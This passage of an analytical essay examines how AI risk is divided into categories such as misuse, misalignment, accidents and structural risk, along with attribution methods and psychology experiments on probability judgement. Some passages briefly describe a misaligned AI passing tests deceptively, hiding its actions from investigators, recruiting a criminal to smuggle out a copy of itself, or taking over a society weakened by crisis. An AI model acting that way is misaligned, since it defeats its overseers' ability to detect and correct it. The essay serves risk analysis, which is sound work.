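The Tuesday division fails all three tests. The day of the week doesn't help predict anything of interest about a catastrophe. Disinformation posted on Monday still circulates on Tuesday, so the two days' harms interact heavily. A ban on Tuesday posts would mostly move them to Wednesday.

These results depend on facts about the world. If an electricity company switched off its backup systems every Tuesday for maintenance, an attack on a Tuesday would be more likely to cause a long blackout, so the day of the week would belong in the analysis.

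Knowing whether a harm came from misuse or misalignment helps predict other facts about it. Misuse implies that some person wanted the harm and had access to a capable system, so investigators have someone to look for. The AI might also have prevented the harm by refusing. With misalignment, there may be no such person. The same bad goals may also be present in every copy of the system, and a capable system may behave well during tests because it has something to gain from passing them.

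The other two tests give mixed results. Checking customers' identities makes misuse harder and does nothing about a model with bad goals. But training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make misalignment less likely and misuse easier, since it also makes the model more useful to a terrorist. A rush to release new models could make both more likely. So the division seems fairly natural, but it doesn't justify assuming that the two risks are independent.

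### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers often class misalignment as a kind of accident. Bales, for example, counts it as an accident when an AI system competently pursues an undesirable goal and no human intended the harm. In GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that dividing risks into accidents and misuse misses some of them, such as the risk that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. They recommend adding a "structural perspective" that examines how AI shapes, and is shaped by, the often competitive environments in which people develop and use it.

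Suppose AI lets two rival states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles. Neither can be sure that its missiles would survive a first strike, so each has more reason to strike first in a crisis. War becomes more likely, even though no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has used one maliciously in the ordinary sense.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, presents "structural risk" primarily as a perspective that someone can take on any risk, rather than as a third category. Taking this perspective means looking for incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. The post compares this to preventing avalanches by considering how steep the hiking trails are, instead of trying to stop each hiker who might set one off.

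The post's examples overlap with the older categories of accident and misuse. Before an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. That involves bad incentives, but the post says it could also count as an accident. Researchers who want a good reputation may publish language models that other people then use for misinformation, which is both structural and misuse. Only some cases fall outside both older categories, such as when competent companies and armies with no bad intentions gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind.

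The post argues that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Suppose that removing all malice would prevent 40% of the expected harm, removing all incompetence would prevent 50%, and fixing all the incentives would prevent 70%. These add up to 160% because some harms are counted more than once. A harm that needs both a malicious person and a bad incentive, for example, would be prevented by removing either. The post suggests asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk. The 70% answers that question, but it isn't the proportion of the risk that is structural.

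Part of the confusion may come from the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four meanings: an unwanted event (such as an AI takeover), a cause of one (such as insufficient testing), the probability of one, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. A list of accidents, misuse and structure mixes kinds of event with a kind of cause, which helps explain why its entries overlap.

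A commenter on the post objected to the accident category as well. The commenter thought the Uber engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would make the car less safe, so they chose to put appearances ahead of safety. One of the post's authors largely agreed and now thinks the categories mostly add unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of them.

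The comments also mention a legal scale that runs from intended harm through a known side effect, recklessness (knowing that harm might follow) and negligence (failing to know what one should have known) to true accident. This scale handles the Uber case better than a choice between accident and misuse, because it distinguishes people by how far they foresaw the danger. It helps less with the nuclear case, where the problem comes from how two states respond to each other and not from what either failed to foresee.

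Accident and misuse look like clusters in Boyd's sense, with clear cases and a blurred boundary between them. Structure belongs on a separate axis, so an analyst could record for each scenario both whether anyone intended the harm and how much incentives contributed to it.

### Harms that build on one another

A division with clear categories can still mislead if its factors cause most of their harm in combination. Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

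Kasirzadeh criticizes the habit of treating existential risks and social risks, such as disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, as separate categories. People usually separate them by how far the harm spreads and whether society can recover. She finds this practical but thinks researchers have neglected how social risks could grow into existential ones. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns about AI "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the harms that concern Gebru are early stages of the outcome Hinton fears.

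In a toy version of the hypothesis, a society can survive any two of three disruptions: a flood of disinformation, a wave of cyberattacks and mass unemployment. All three together weaken it so much that an ordinary financial crisis would destroy it. If each disruption has a 50% chance, the crisis has a 40% chance and all four are independent, the risk of collapse is 50% × 50% × 50% × 40% = 5%. An analyst who asks whether each disruption could end civilisation by itself will answer no each time and report a risk of zero. The error comes from treating three steps of one pathway as three separate pathways.

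Bales's polycrisis model has a similar structure and consists of three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is "natural and useful" to consider separately, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentration of wealth and power. The second is that interactions between these harms will make the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the result will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

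The second claim makes it hard to say how much each factor contributes. Suppose disinformation alone would do 2 units of harm, unemployment alone would also do 2, and the two together would do 10. Preventing disinformation then reduces the harm by 8 units, since only the 2 from unemployment remain. Preventing unemployment also reduces it by 8. The two reductions add up to 16 units, which is more than the total harm of 10.

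Bales concentrates on a mechanism that many of the interactions share, rather than arguing for them pair by pair. Several AI harms weaken society's capacity to respond to challenges of any kind. Rising inequality can cause unrest. Repeated attacks can use up a government's money and attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

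From there Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe: an extreme and lasting concentration of power, a gradual handover of society's decisions to AI systems, and a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales argues that a takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis, because an AI wouldn't need to be as capable to succeed and people would be worse at noticing and stopping the attempt.

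Interactions between risks can also reduce harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that would lower other risks, but sets such cases aside because the article is about how things could go badly wrong. Its stated aim is to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. Neither the article nor Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis includes an estimate of how strong the interactions would be on balance.

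*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a conference talk, goes further and questions whether it makes sense to separate risks at all. The speaker imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads only because of international trade. Transport cuts meant to stop it combine with climate change to cause famines, and civilisation collapses only because all of these happen together. Asking which of them was "the" existential risk seems pointless. The speaker would rather talk about contributors to overall risk, including vulnerabilities and poor responses, and would put more effort into making the whole system resilient. The speaker calls this a different worldview and admits that the talk can't fully prove it.

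Simon gives some reason to doubt the strongest version of this. He holds that systems in which nearly everything affects nearly everything else about equally are far rarer than nearly decomposable ones. Bales's shared mechanism also looks a lot like Simon's exception for consumption, a single part with strong links to most of the others. An analyst can handle such a part by making it a separate factor.

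Suppose there is a 20% chance that society's capacity to respond will be weak. A disastrous cyberattack and a disastrous engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance if it is weak and a 1% chance if it is strong, so the overall chance of each is 20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.8%. Treating the two as independent gives about a 0.08% chance of both. If they are independent only once society's capacity is known, the correct figure is 0.21%, more than two and a half times as high. An analyst can still list the cyberattack and the pandemic as separate factors if they estimate the chance of each under both weak and strong capacity. This doesn't capture feedback, in which each disaster weakens society further, but it is better than ignoring the connection.

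Lists make such connections easy to miss. Simon observes that an outline can show how its main headings relate to each other and how the points under each heading relate, but not how a point under one heading relates to a point under another. A report with one chapter on cyberattacks and another on biological weapons could therefore miss the possibility, mentioned by Bales, that hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make AI-designed weapons.

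### More than one good division

Even Plato's metaphor may not support the idea of a single correct division. *Plato's joints* examines real animal joints from the perspectives of the butcher and the biologist, and concludes that the body has no single natural division into skeletal parts. An adult skull, for instance, is one piece to a butcher and many bones to an anatomist. Both have good reasons for their division, and neither is making the bad butcher's mistake that Socrates warned about.

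An anti-realist about categories would go further and deny that any division is natural apart from someone's purposes. The tests above leave room for this view. Whether membership "predicts further facts" depends on which facts someone cares about. A police officer wants to know whether there is a culprit, while an engineer wants to know whether other copies of the system have the same fault. Someone also has to choose how weak an interaction must be to count as negligible. Simon notes that the better the approximation someone insists on, the fewer systems qualify as nearly decomposable under his definition. Bales says that the claim about separate harms is partly pragmatic and that naturalness is a matter of degree. Some authors openly design their categories for a particular purpose, as the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do with their four ways that humanity might survive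 AI.

But the usefulness of a division also depends on facts about the world. Once the police officer has decided to look for culprits, sorting incidents by intent helps and sorting them by weekday doesn't. No change of purpose would make the misdents of 2027 resemble earlier ones. So the sensible position is probably that several divisions of AI risk can be equally good, many more are bad, and the difference depends partly on the world and partly on what someone wants to know.

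The same issue arises when people divide possible futures by how dangerous they are. Suppose two people both put the chance of surviving advanced AI at 50%. One thinks something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide the outcome. The other thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to align, which would give humanity a 99% chance of survival, or very hard to align, which would give it a 1% chance. Only the second person has reason to pay for research into how hard alignment is, because the answer would move that person's estimate to 99% or 1%.

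One can always produce a division that looks like the second person's. The coin-toss futures can be split into those where the coin lands heads and everyone survives, and those where it lands tails and nobody does. They can be split just as correctly into two halves with a 50% chance of survival in each. Neither split helps someone who can't predict or influence the coin. This is the argument for the view that splitting possible worlds helps with decisions only if the split follows real differences between them that are relevant to the choice at hand.

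The word "only" is a little too strong. Two identical AI systems on either side of a national border pose the same danger, and the border marks no difference in how that danger arises. But a regulator whose powers stop at the border still has to divide the risk there.

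## What makes a division useful for decisions

The regulator at the border needs a division that fits what a regulator can do. An insurer or an engineer looking at the same AI system would need a different one. More generally, Nickerson and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies these five criteria to its classification of people who might misuse AI models. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) gives a longer list, which adds that each object should belong to only one category and that different people should put it in the same category.

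Those lists are for taxonomies of any kind, not only taxonomies of risks. For a risk that someone has to act on, five criteria seem most important. The assessor should have evidence for estimating each factor. The factors should cover the whole risk, and they should call for different responses. Different people should apply the factors in the same way, and the division should be worth the work it takes.

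Because estimates need evidence, it helps to separate what people know a lot about from what they know little about. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts existential risks into natural ones (such as asteroids), ones that humans already cause, and future ones. Separating out the natural risks is useful, although *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* calls these categories "somewhat arbitrary". Humanity has lived with natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If they had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the true figure is very probably much lower. This argument is somewhat weakened because nobody would be here to notice a different outcome. AI has no comparable record, so an assessor who grouped it with asteroids would lose the one part of the estimate that rests on evidence.

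Coverage matters most to someone who needs to know the total risk. A company choosing between two safeguards can ignore any pathway that neither safeguard affects, but an insurer setting a price has to include those pathways too.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, splits a risk if assessing it would take two different test methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. Under bias and fairness, for example, auditors need statistics for unequal outcomes, content analysis for harmful portrayals of a group, and long-term monitoring for bias that changes over time. This rule currently produces 70 subcategories. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly makes a finer distinction only if it supports a different way of reducing the risk.

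Agreement between users is something researchers can measure. *SoK* (2026) describes how three researchers built a taxonomy of what influences the response to cyberattacks. Each sorted the same influences alone, and they then compared results using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement you would expect from chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

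Their agreement score was only 0.39, which means they agreed in about 70% of cases if chance alone would make two people agree half the time. The researchers blamed ambiguous category names and thin descriptions, and rewrote both. The score for the complete taxonomy was 0.527, or about 76% agreement on the same assumption. If analysts of AI incidents disagreed that often, a reported rise in misuse might only mean that a different person had classified the incidents.

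A division is worth making if it could change a decision. Suppose the electricity company can afford only one of two defences. The first would halve the risk of a week-long blackout from government attacks, and the second would eliminate the risk from all other attackers. If the company knows only that the total risk is 3%, and guesses that governments account for half of it, the second defence looks better because it would cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.75. But the company's refined estimate gave 2.7% to governments and 0.3% to everyone else, so the first defence would cut the risk by 1.35 points and the second by only 0.3. If a week-long blackout costs £200 million, choosing the first defence instead of the second saves an extra £2.1 million on average.

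The company doesn't know this before it pays for the study. If it sees a 10% chance that the study would change its choice in this way, and otherwise expects no benefit, the study is worth £210,000. If it would buy the defence against governments anyway, the study is worth nothing for this decision.

### When the criteria conflict

Few divisions do well on every criterion. Splitting attackers into governments and everyone else is useful because the two groups call for different responses, but attackers hide who they are, so two analysts with the same evidence may disagree about who was responsible. Sorting attacks by how the attacker got in, such as through a stolen password or a supplier's software, would be more consistent, because the company's records usually show it. But governments and criminal gangs both steal passwords, so this would group their attacks together even though the company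 expects 60% of government break-ins to cause a week-long blackout, compared with 10% of other break-ins.

Limiting a division to risks with good evidence also reduces its coverage. *Measuring What Matters* advises organisations to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms, such as a chatbot giving unqualified medical advice, because considering existential risk gives them little practical guidance today. This is reasonable for a company about to launch a chatbot, but someone estimating the total risk from AI would be leaving out the largest harms because they are the hardest to measure.

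A more detailed division takes more work to use, and the work can grow much faster than the number of categories. The taxonomy of threat actors, which is concise by its own assessment, describes each actor by six attributes with 29 tiers in total. If five attributes had five tiers each and the sixth had four, there would be 12,500 possible profiles. An analyst can describe a handful of important attackers this way, but could not estimate a probability for every profile.

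Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that defining categories of risk requires value choices, which can have important implications for the resulting ranking. Suppose someone gives misuse of AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment a 4% chance, so misuse ranks first. If the same person lists misuse by governments (3%) and misuse by others (2%) separately, misalignment ranks first. An agency that funds the top-ranked risk would then switch from misuse to misalignment, even though it had learned nothing new about either.

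Morgan and colleagues suggest considering several ways of categorising the risks and drawing on each. Repeating the ranking with different categories could also be useful. They doubt that government agencies have the resources or patience for this, but think other groups might do it instead. The choice of categories has practical consequences because, according to the US National Academies, national and international bodies have adopted ranking methods from this research.

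### Three divisions made for a purpose

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, divide large-scale harms from AI by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with the failure they want to avoid and ask a question at each branch. Like Herrington's map, such a tree can cover every possibility, but Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't guarantee it is useful, since asking whether the day of the month is a prime number also covers every case. They consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

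The division has six types of risk. One covers harms where nobody in particular is responsible for the technology. Two cover AI whose effects turn out bigger or worse than its creators expected. The others are wilful indifference by the creators, weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states.

The type with nobody in charge is probably the most valuable, because it is easy to overlook. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between many companies' trading algorithms cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes. Auditing each company separately might not have revealed the problem. Critch and Russell therefore recommend that some institution monitor how such systems interact worldwide. The type also helps guard against gaps in the list, since the other five all depend on what the creators intended, and sometimes there is no single creator.

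An engineer would get less from this division, because it can put much the same technical fault in different categories. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, classed as "worse than expected", software for mediating between governments learns to increase engagement and ends up making the governments dependent on it. In another, a company's software learns to make users cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. This counts as "wilful indifference" because the company carries on after some employees complain. Critch and Russell also say that indifference makes the unexpected harms more likely, so it is partly a cause of other items on the list.

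Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by what would reduce them. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. It has four risk areas:

| Area | What happens | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors |
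| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | Better oversight in training, plus monitoring and limits on what the AI can access |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems | New norms or institutions |

A developer's engineers can use this division to decide what to work on. Shah and colleagues say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the defences against misuse and misalignment will still help in such cases, but say future work should look for defences designed for combined risks.

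The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets mistakes aside because they seem much less likely to cause severe harm. It sets structural risks aside because a developer can do less about them, although it calls them "a much bigger category". These priorities make sense for a developer, but a government that adopted them would neglect the risks that governments are best placed to handle. The paper's categories also leave out harm that the developer itself intends, since its definition of misuse would not cover a company that used its own AI to seize power.

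The areas can also be hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. To be sure this was a mistake and not misalignment, investigators would have to find out what the AI knew, and the paper uses "know" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias learned in training.

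Dividing the work by area can also hide side effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from misalignment from 4% to 2% but raises the risk from misuse from 3% to 4%. If the two can't happen together, the total falls from 7% to 6%, so a team that measures only misalignment would report twice the real benefit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle.

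Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, have a narrower purpose, which is to monitor a single AI system while people are using it. Their model watches the system's behaviour and continually estimates how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models or algorithms. Risk here means expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing £50 million and a 10% chance of losing £1 million, for example, add up to an expected loss of £600,000. The model divides this total into three parts:

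R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Such a division could help an operator decide where to look when something goes wrong. If the grid agent overloads a line, the cause might be missing maintenance records, a failing chip or bad planning by the model, and each needs a different repair.

Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the three components in the equation are causally independent, or that how much each contributes can be determined from behaviour alone. Any interaction between components is included in the components' separate figures, in a way that depends on the rating procedure. The equation leaves out the setting in which people use the system, human oversight, external tools and interactions with other AI systems, though an operator could add terms for these.

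Suppose a system's data includes instructions for making a pathogen, and its model is clever enough to follow them. The expected harm is £10 million, but removing either the data or the clever model would reduce it to zero. The equation allows assigning all £10 million to the data, all of it to the model, or £5 million to each. The operator sets a limit for each component, but the paper's test compares only the total risk with the total of the limits. The split therefore doesn't change whether the system passes, though it does affect which component the operator restricts.

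### Why shares of a risk mislead

People often want to know what share of a risk comes from each factor. Epidemiologists answer a version of this question with the attributable fraction, the proportion of the harm that would disappear if the factor did:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the factor) / risk now

This is how they might say what proportion of lung cancer is due to smoking. The fractions need not add up to 100%, as in the earlier example of malice, incompetence and bad incentives. The problem is especially clear when several events together cause a catastrophe. Animal extinctions often have many causes, and Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, considers how several events could together cause human extinction, including cases where two events are both necessary.

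Suppose there is a 2% chance that a nuclear war and a pandemic will together kill everyone, and no chance that either will do it alone. Preventing either one would remove the whole 2%, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two fractions sum to 200%. Both fractions are correct, because each measures how much of the risk would disappear if we removed that factor. But they aren't shares of the total risk, so they don't justify splitting a budget equally between the two. If preventing the war costs far less than preventing the pandemic, the whole budget should probably go to preventing the war.

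Fractions can also add up to less than 100%. If the war and the pandemic were both certain to happen, and either was enough to cause extinction, preventing just one of them would not reduce the risk, so both fractions would be 0%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, always produces shares that add up to the total. To calculate it, you start with none of the factors, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the risk. You repeat this for every possible order and average each factor's increases. If the war and the pandemic are both necessary, whichever you add last raises the risk by 2 percentage points and the other by nothing, so each gets an average of 1 point, or 50% of the total.

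This is a reasonable way to divide blame or clean-up costs, but it's a poor guide to prevention, because stopping the war would remove all of the risk, not half.

Shapley shares, like equal shares of probability, depend on how someone groups the factors. Suppose a blackout happened because an AI company supplied a model with bad goals and the electricity company failed to contain it. Both failures were necessary, so each gets 50% of the blame. The AI company's lawyer then divides the failure to contain the model into two, one in monitoring and one in access controls, because either safeguard would have prevented the blackout had it worked. Each of the three necessary factors now comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. The AI company's share of the blame has fallen from a half to a third only because its lawyer divided the factors differently.

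The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a variant that first divides the total among groups of factors, then divides each group's share among its factors. Putting the two safeguards in one group would restore the AI company's 50%, but someone has to choose the groups.

### How risks combine

Even independent risks don't have fixed shares of the total. Ord discusses how separate existential risks combine in *The Precipice*. If one independent risk is 10% and another is 90%, the chance of surviving both is 90% × 10% = 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk only cuts the total to 90%, because it helps only if the other catastrophe doesn't happen. Removing the larger risk cuts the total to 10%, which is 81 times as large a reduction, even though the larger risk is only nine times as probable.

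This complicates Ord's rule for spending money. As *A Critique of The Precipice* quotes it, his Principle of Proportionality is that if several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". Dividing a budget of £100 million in proportion to probability gives the 10% risk £10 million. Dividing it in proportion to Shapley value, which is 5.5 points for the smaller risk and 85.5 for the larger, gives the 10% risk £6 million. Dividing it in proportion to how much good it would do to remove each risk gives the 10% risk only £1.2 million.

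The choice of method hardly matters when the risks are smaller. If the risks were 1% and 9%, the same three methods would give the smaller risk between £9.3 million and £10 million. So the choice matters much more to someone who thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity than to someone who thinks every existential risk is small.

The critique's objection to another part of the rule is that Ord hardly tries to estimate how tractable the risks are, although some differ a good deal. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation. Nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so extra money may well achieve less on AI risk. This seems right but incomplete, since the lack of a precise account could also be a reason to fund research into one.

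When the factors are steps, their sizes are even less useful for deciding where to intervene. The company's risk from attacks was 30% × 25% × 40% = 3%. Halving any of these steps halves the total, so the company should look for the one that is cheapest to halve, whether or not it is the largest. Chances of survival also multiply, so raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% is worth more than raising another from 40% to 80% (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025, *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*).

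People who study global health divide deaths by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much ill health there would be if nobody smoked. Ord asks a similar question about what he calls existential risk factors, which increase the chance of a catastrophe without necessarily causing one. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that eliminating it might remove as much as a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He put that risk at about one in six, so the reduction could be more than one percentage point, perhaps more than from eliminating every natural risk.

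A government can compare this figure directly with the benefit of an AI treaty or a vaccine programme, because all of them are measured in percentage points of total risk. But adding war to a list that already contains AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons would count some of the risk twice, because part of the danger from war is that it makes those other risks worse.

Risk factors are hard to separate from direct causes. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum post, treats conflict as a risk factor unless it is severe enough to cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and puts conflict that severe in another category. An analyst therefore can't classify a future war without knowing whether it will have one of those outcomes. A commenter who proposed a tidier version admitted that stable authoritarianism fits two of its branches. The author accepted most of the suggestions and called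 the boundary between causes and risk factors "fuzzy".

### Useful but not natural, and the reverse

Dividing two identical AI systems by country is useful to a regulator, but it isn't natural. The division between mistakes and misalignment is much more natural, since it helps predict what an AI will do next. An AI that knowingly causes a blackout might try again, and might hide what it is doing from investigators. An AI that caused one only because it lacked a maintenance record probably won't do either. The electricity company needs to know which kind of AI it has, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a bigger backup generator doesn't, because its patients need the same power in either case.

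If the hospital has enough fuel for 72 hours, it would do better to divide blackouts into those that last less than 72 hours and those that last longer. Nothing changes in the grid at 72 hours, and the hospital would have to move the cutoff if it bought another tank of fuel.

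## Experiments on judging a whole and its parts

A coherent assessor gives the same combined risk no matter how the risk is divided, but most people don't. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly shifted people's estimates of how likely an event is by changing the list of cases they see, without changing the event.

### A car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered reasons why a car might not start and had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three branches missing, and should have assigned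 the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

| Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column comes from the group that saw the full tree. They gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to vandalism, which add up to 46.8% with their 7.8% for other problems. People who saw the shortened trees assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see.

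Experienced mechanics did better, but they raised their estimate for the catch-all only about half as much as they should have. Splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, while adding more detail to the branches had only small effects. So giving a cause its own branch seems to matter more than describing it in detail.

This suggests that when a list of AI pathways ends in "anything else", people will probably give that entry too little weight. But the experiment shows only that people's judgments were inconsistent. It doesn't measure how wrong they were, because the last column is what other people thought, and they may have been wrong about cars. The participants also knew that the car had failed and only had to divide up the causes, while someone estimating the risk from AI also has to judge whether there will be a catastrophe at all.

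### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

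P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts brings to mind at least as much evidence as the general description does, and considering each part separately brings to mind at least as much in total as listing them together.

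Suppose someone asks an engineer at the electricity company whether AI caused last night's blackout. In the engineer's mind, "AI" has a support of 10 and "something else" has 30, so the engineer answers 10/40, or 25%. If the question is whether the cause was "an attack using AI or a blunder by our own AI", the support might rise to 15, making the answer 15/45, or 33%. Now suppose the engineer judges the attack and the blunder in separate questions. Each has a support of 8, against 32 for everything else, so each gets 20%, for a total of 40%. The engineer's probability that AI caused the blackout has risen from 25% to 40% without any new information about it.

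Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the question lists storms, worn-out transformers and human error instead of "something else", the support for the alternative might rise from 30 to 40, which would lower the probability for AI to 10/50, or 20%.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. Students who judged the parts gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists call judgements subadditive when the parts add up to more than the whole, as they do here.

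The students may have taken the choice of question as a hint that the cause was common. To rule this out, the researchers had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number couldn't be taken as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to well over 100%.

*Support Theory* also reports that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many of 100 such cases?" should reduce it a little. The effect was stronger when the evidence was compatible with several of the possibilities. For example, news that AI models have become much better at hacking fits an attack by a government, an attack by a gang and an accident during a security test. Someone who judges these one at a time may raise all three probabilities by too much.

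When there are only two possibilities, the theory predicts that the judgements will add up to 100%. In the blackout example, "AI" gets 25% and "something else" gets 30/40, or 75%. With three or more possibilities, the judgements may not add up to 100%. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a seriously ill patient to 52 doctors and asked each to judge the probability of one outcome. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These averages add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen.

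A report on AI could go wrong in the same way if a different specialist estimated the probability of each pathway and an editor added up the results. To check for this, the editor could also ask each specialist for the probability that their pathway does not happen and for the combined risk.

### When naming the parts lowers the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues compared different ways to unpack the same category. When they listed atypical members, such as "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", people judged a death from disease less likely than when the question just mentioned "disease". This shouldn't happen if listing the parts can only add support. It probably happens because people who read "disease" think of cancer and heart attacks, while people who read the list think of cirrhosis, which kills far fewer people.

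In the blackout example, someone could ask about "an AI that mistranslated a repair manual, an AI that ordered the wrong transformer, or any other AI-related cause". If this wording reduces the support from 10 to 6, the judged probability falls from 25% to 6/36, or 17%, even though the list still covers every AI-related cause.

Judgements can also be superadditive, meaning that the parts add up to less than the whole. In 1999 Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz asked people about obscure facts, such as whether alcohol or petrol has the higher freezing point, and told them that the two were not equal. Some people judged the probability that alcohol's was higher and others the probability that petrol's was, and the two averages added up to less than 100%. This result contradicts support theory, which predicts that two complementary judgements will add up to 100%. People who know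 almost nothing in favour of a claim seem to give it a low probability without noticing that they know just as little in favour of the alternative.

So a long list of AI pathways doesn't necessarily raise the risk estimate. Familiar, vivid scenarios probably raise it, but many AI scenarios are strange, and a list of strange ones may make the whole danger look far-fetched. An advocate who wants to show how many ways things could go wrong might do better to name three plausible ways than to add ten odd ones.

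### The pull towards equal shares

Support theory is about how much evidence a description brings to mind. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich studied a different influence, the number of cases people think there are. They asked some people for the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week. This wording suggests two cases, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases, one for each day. The event is the same, but people gave higher answers with the first wording. This tendency of judged probabilities to shift with the list of cases is called partition dependence. People seem to start by giving each case an equal probability, following the principle of indifference, and then adjust too little.

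The original experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. About half of the participants saw wordings that suggested two cases, and the rest saw wordings that suggested more than two.

| Question | Equal share on the longer list | Average with two cases | Average with the longer list |
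|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 1 in 7 | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| A sports result | 1 in 7 | 27.7% | 25.1% |
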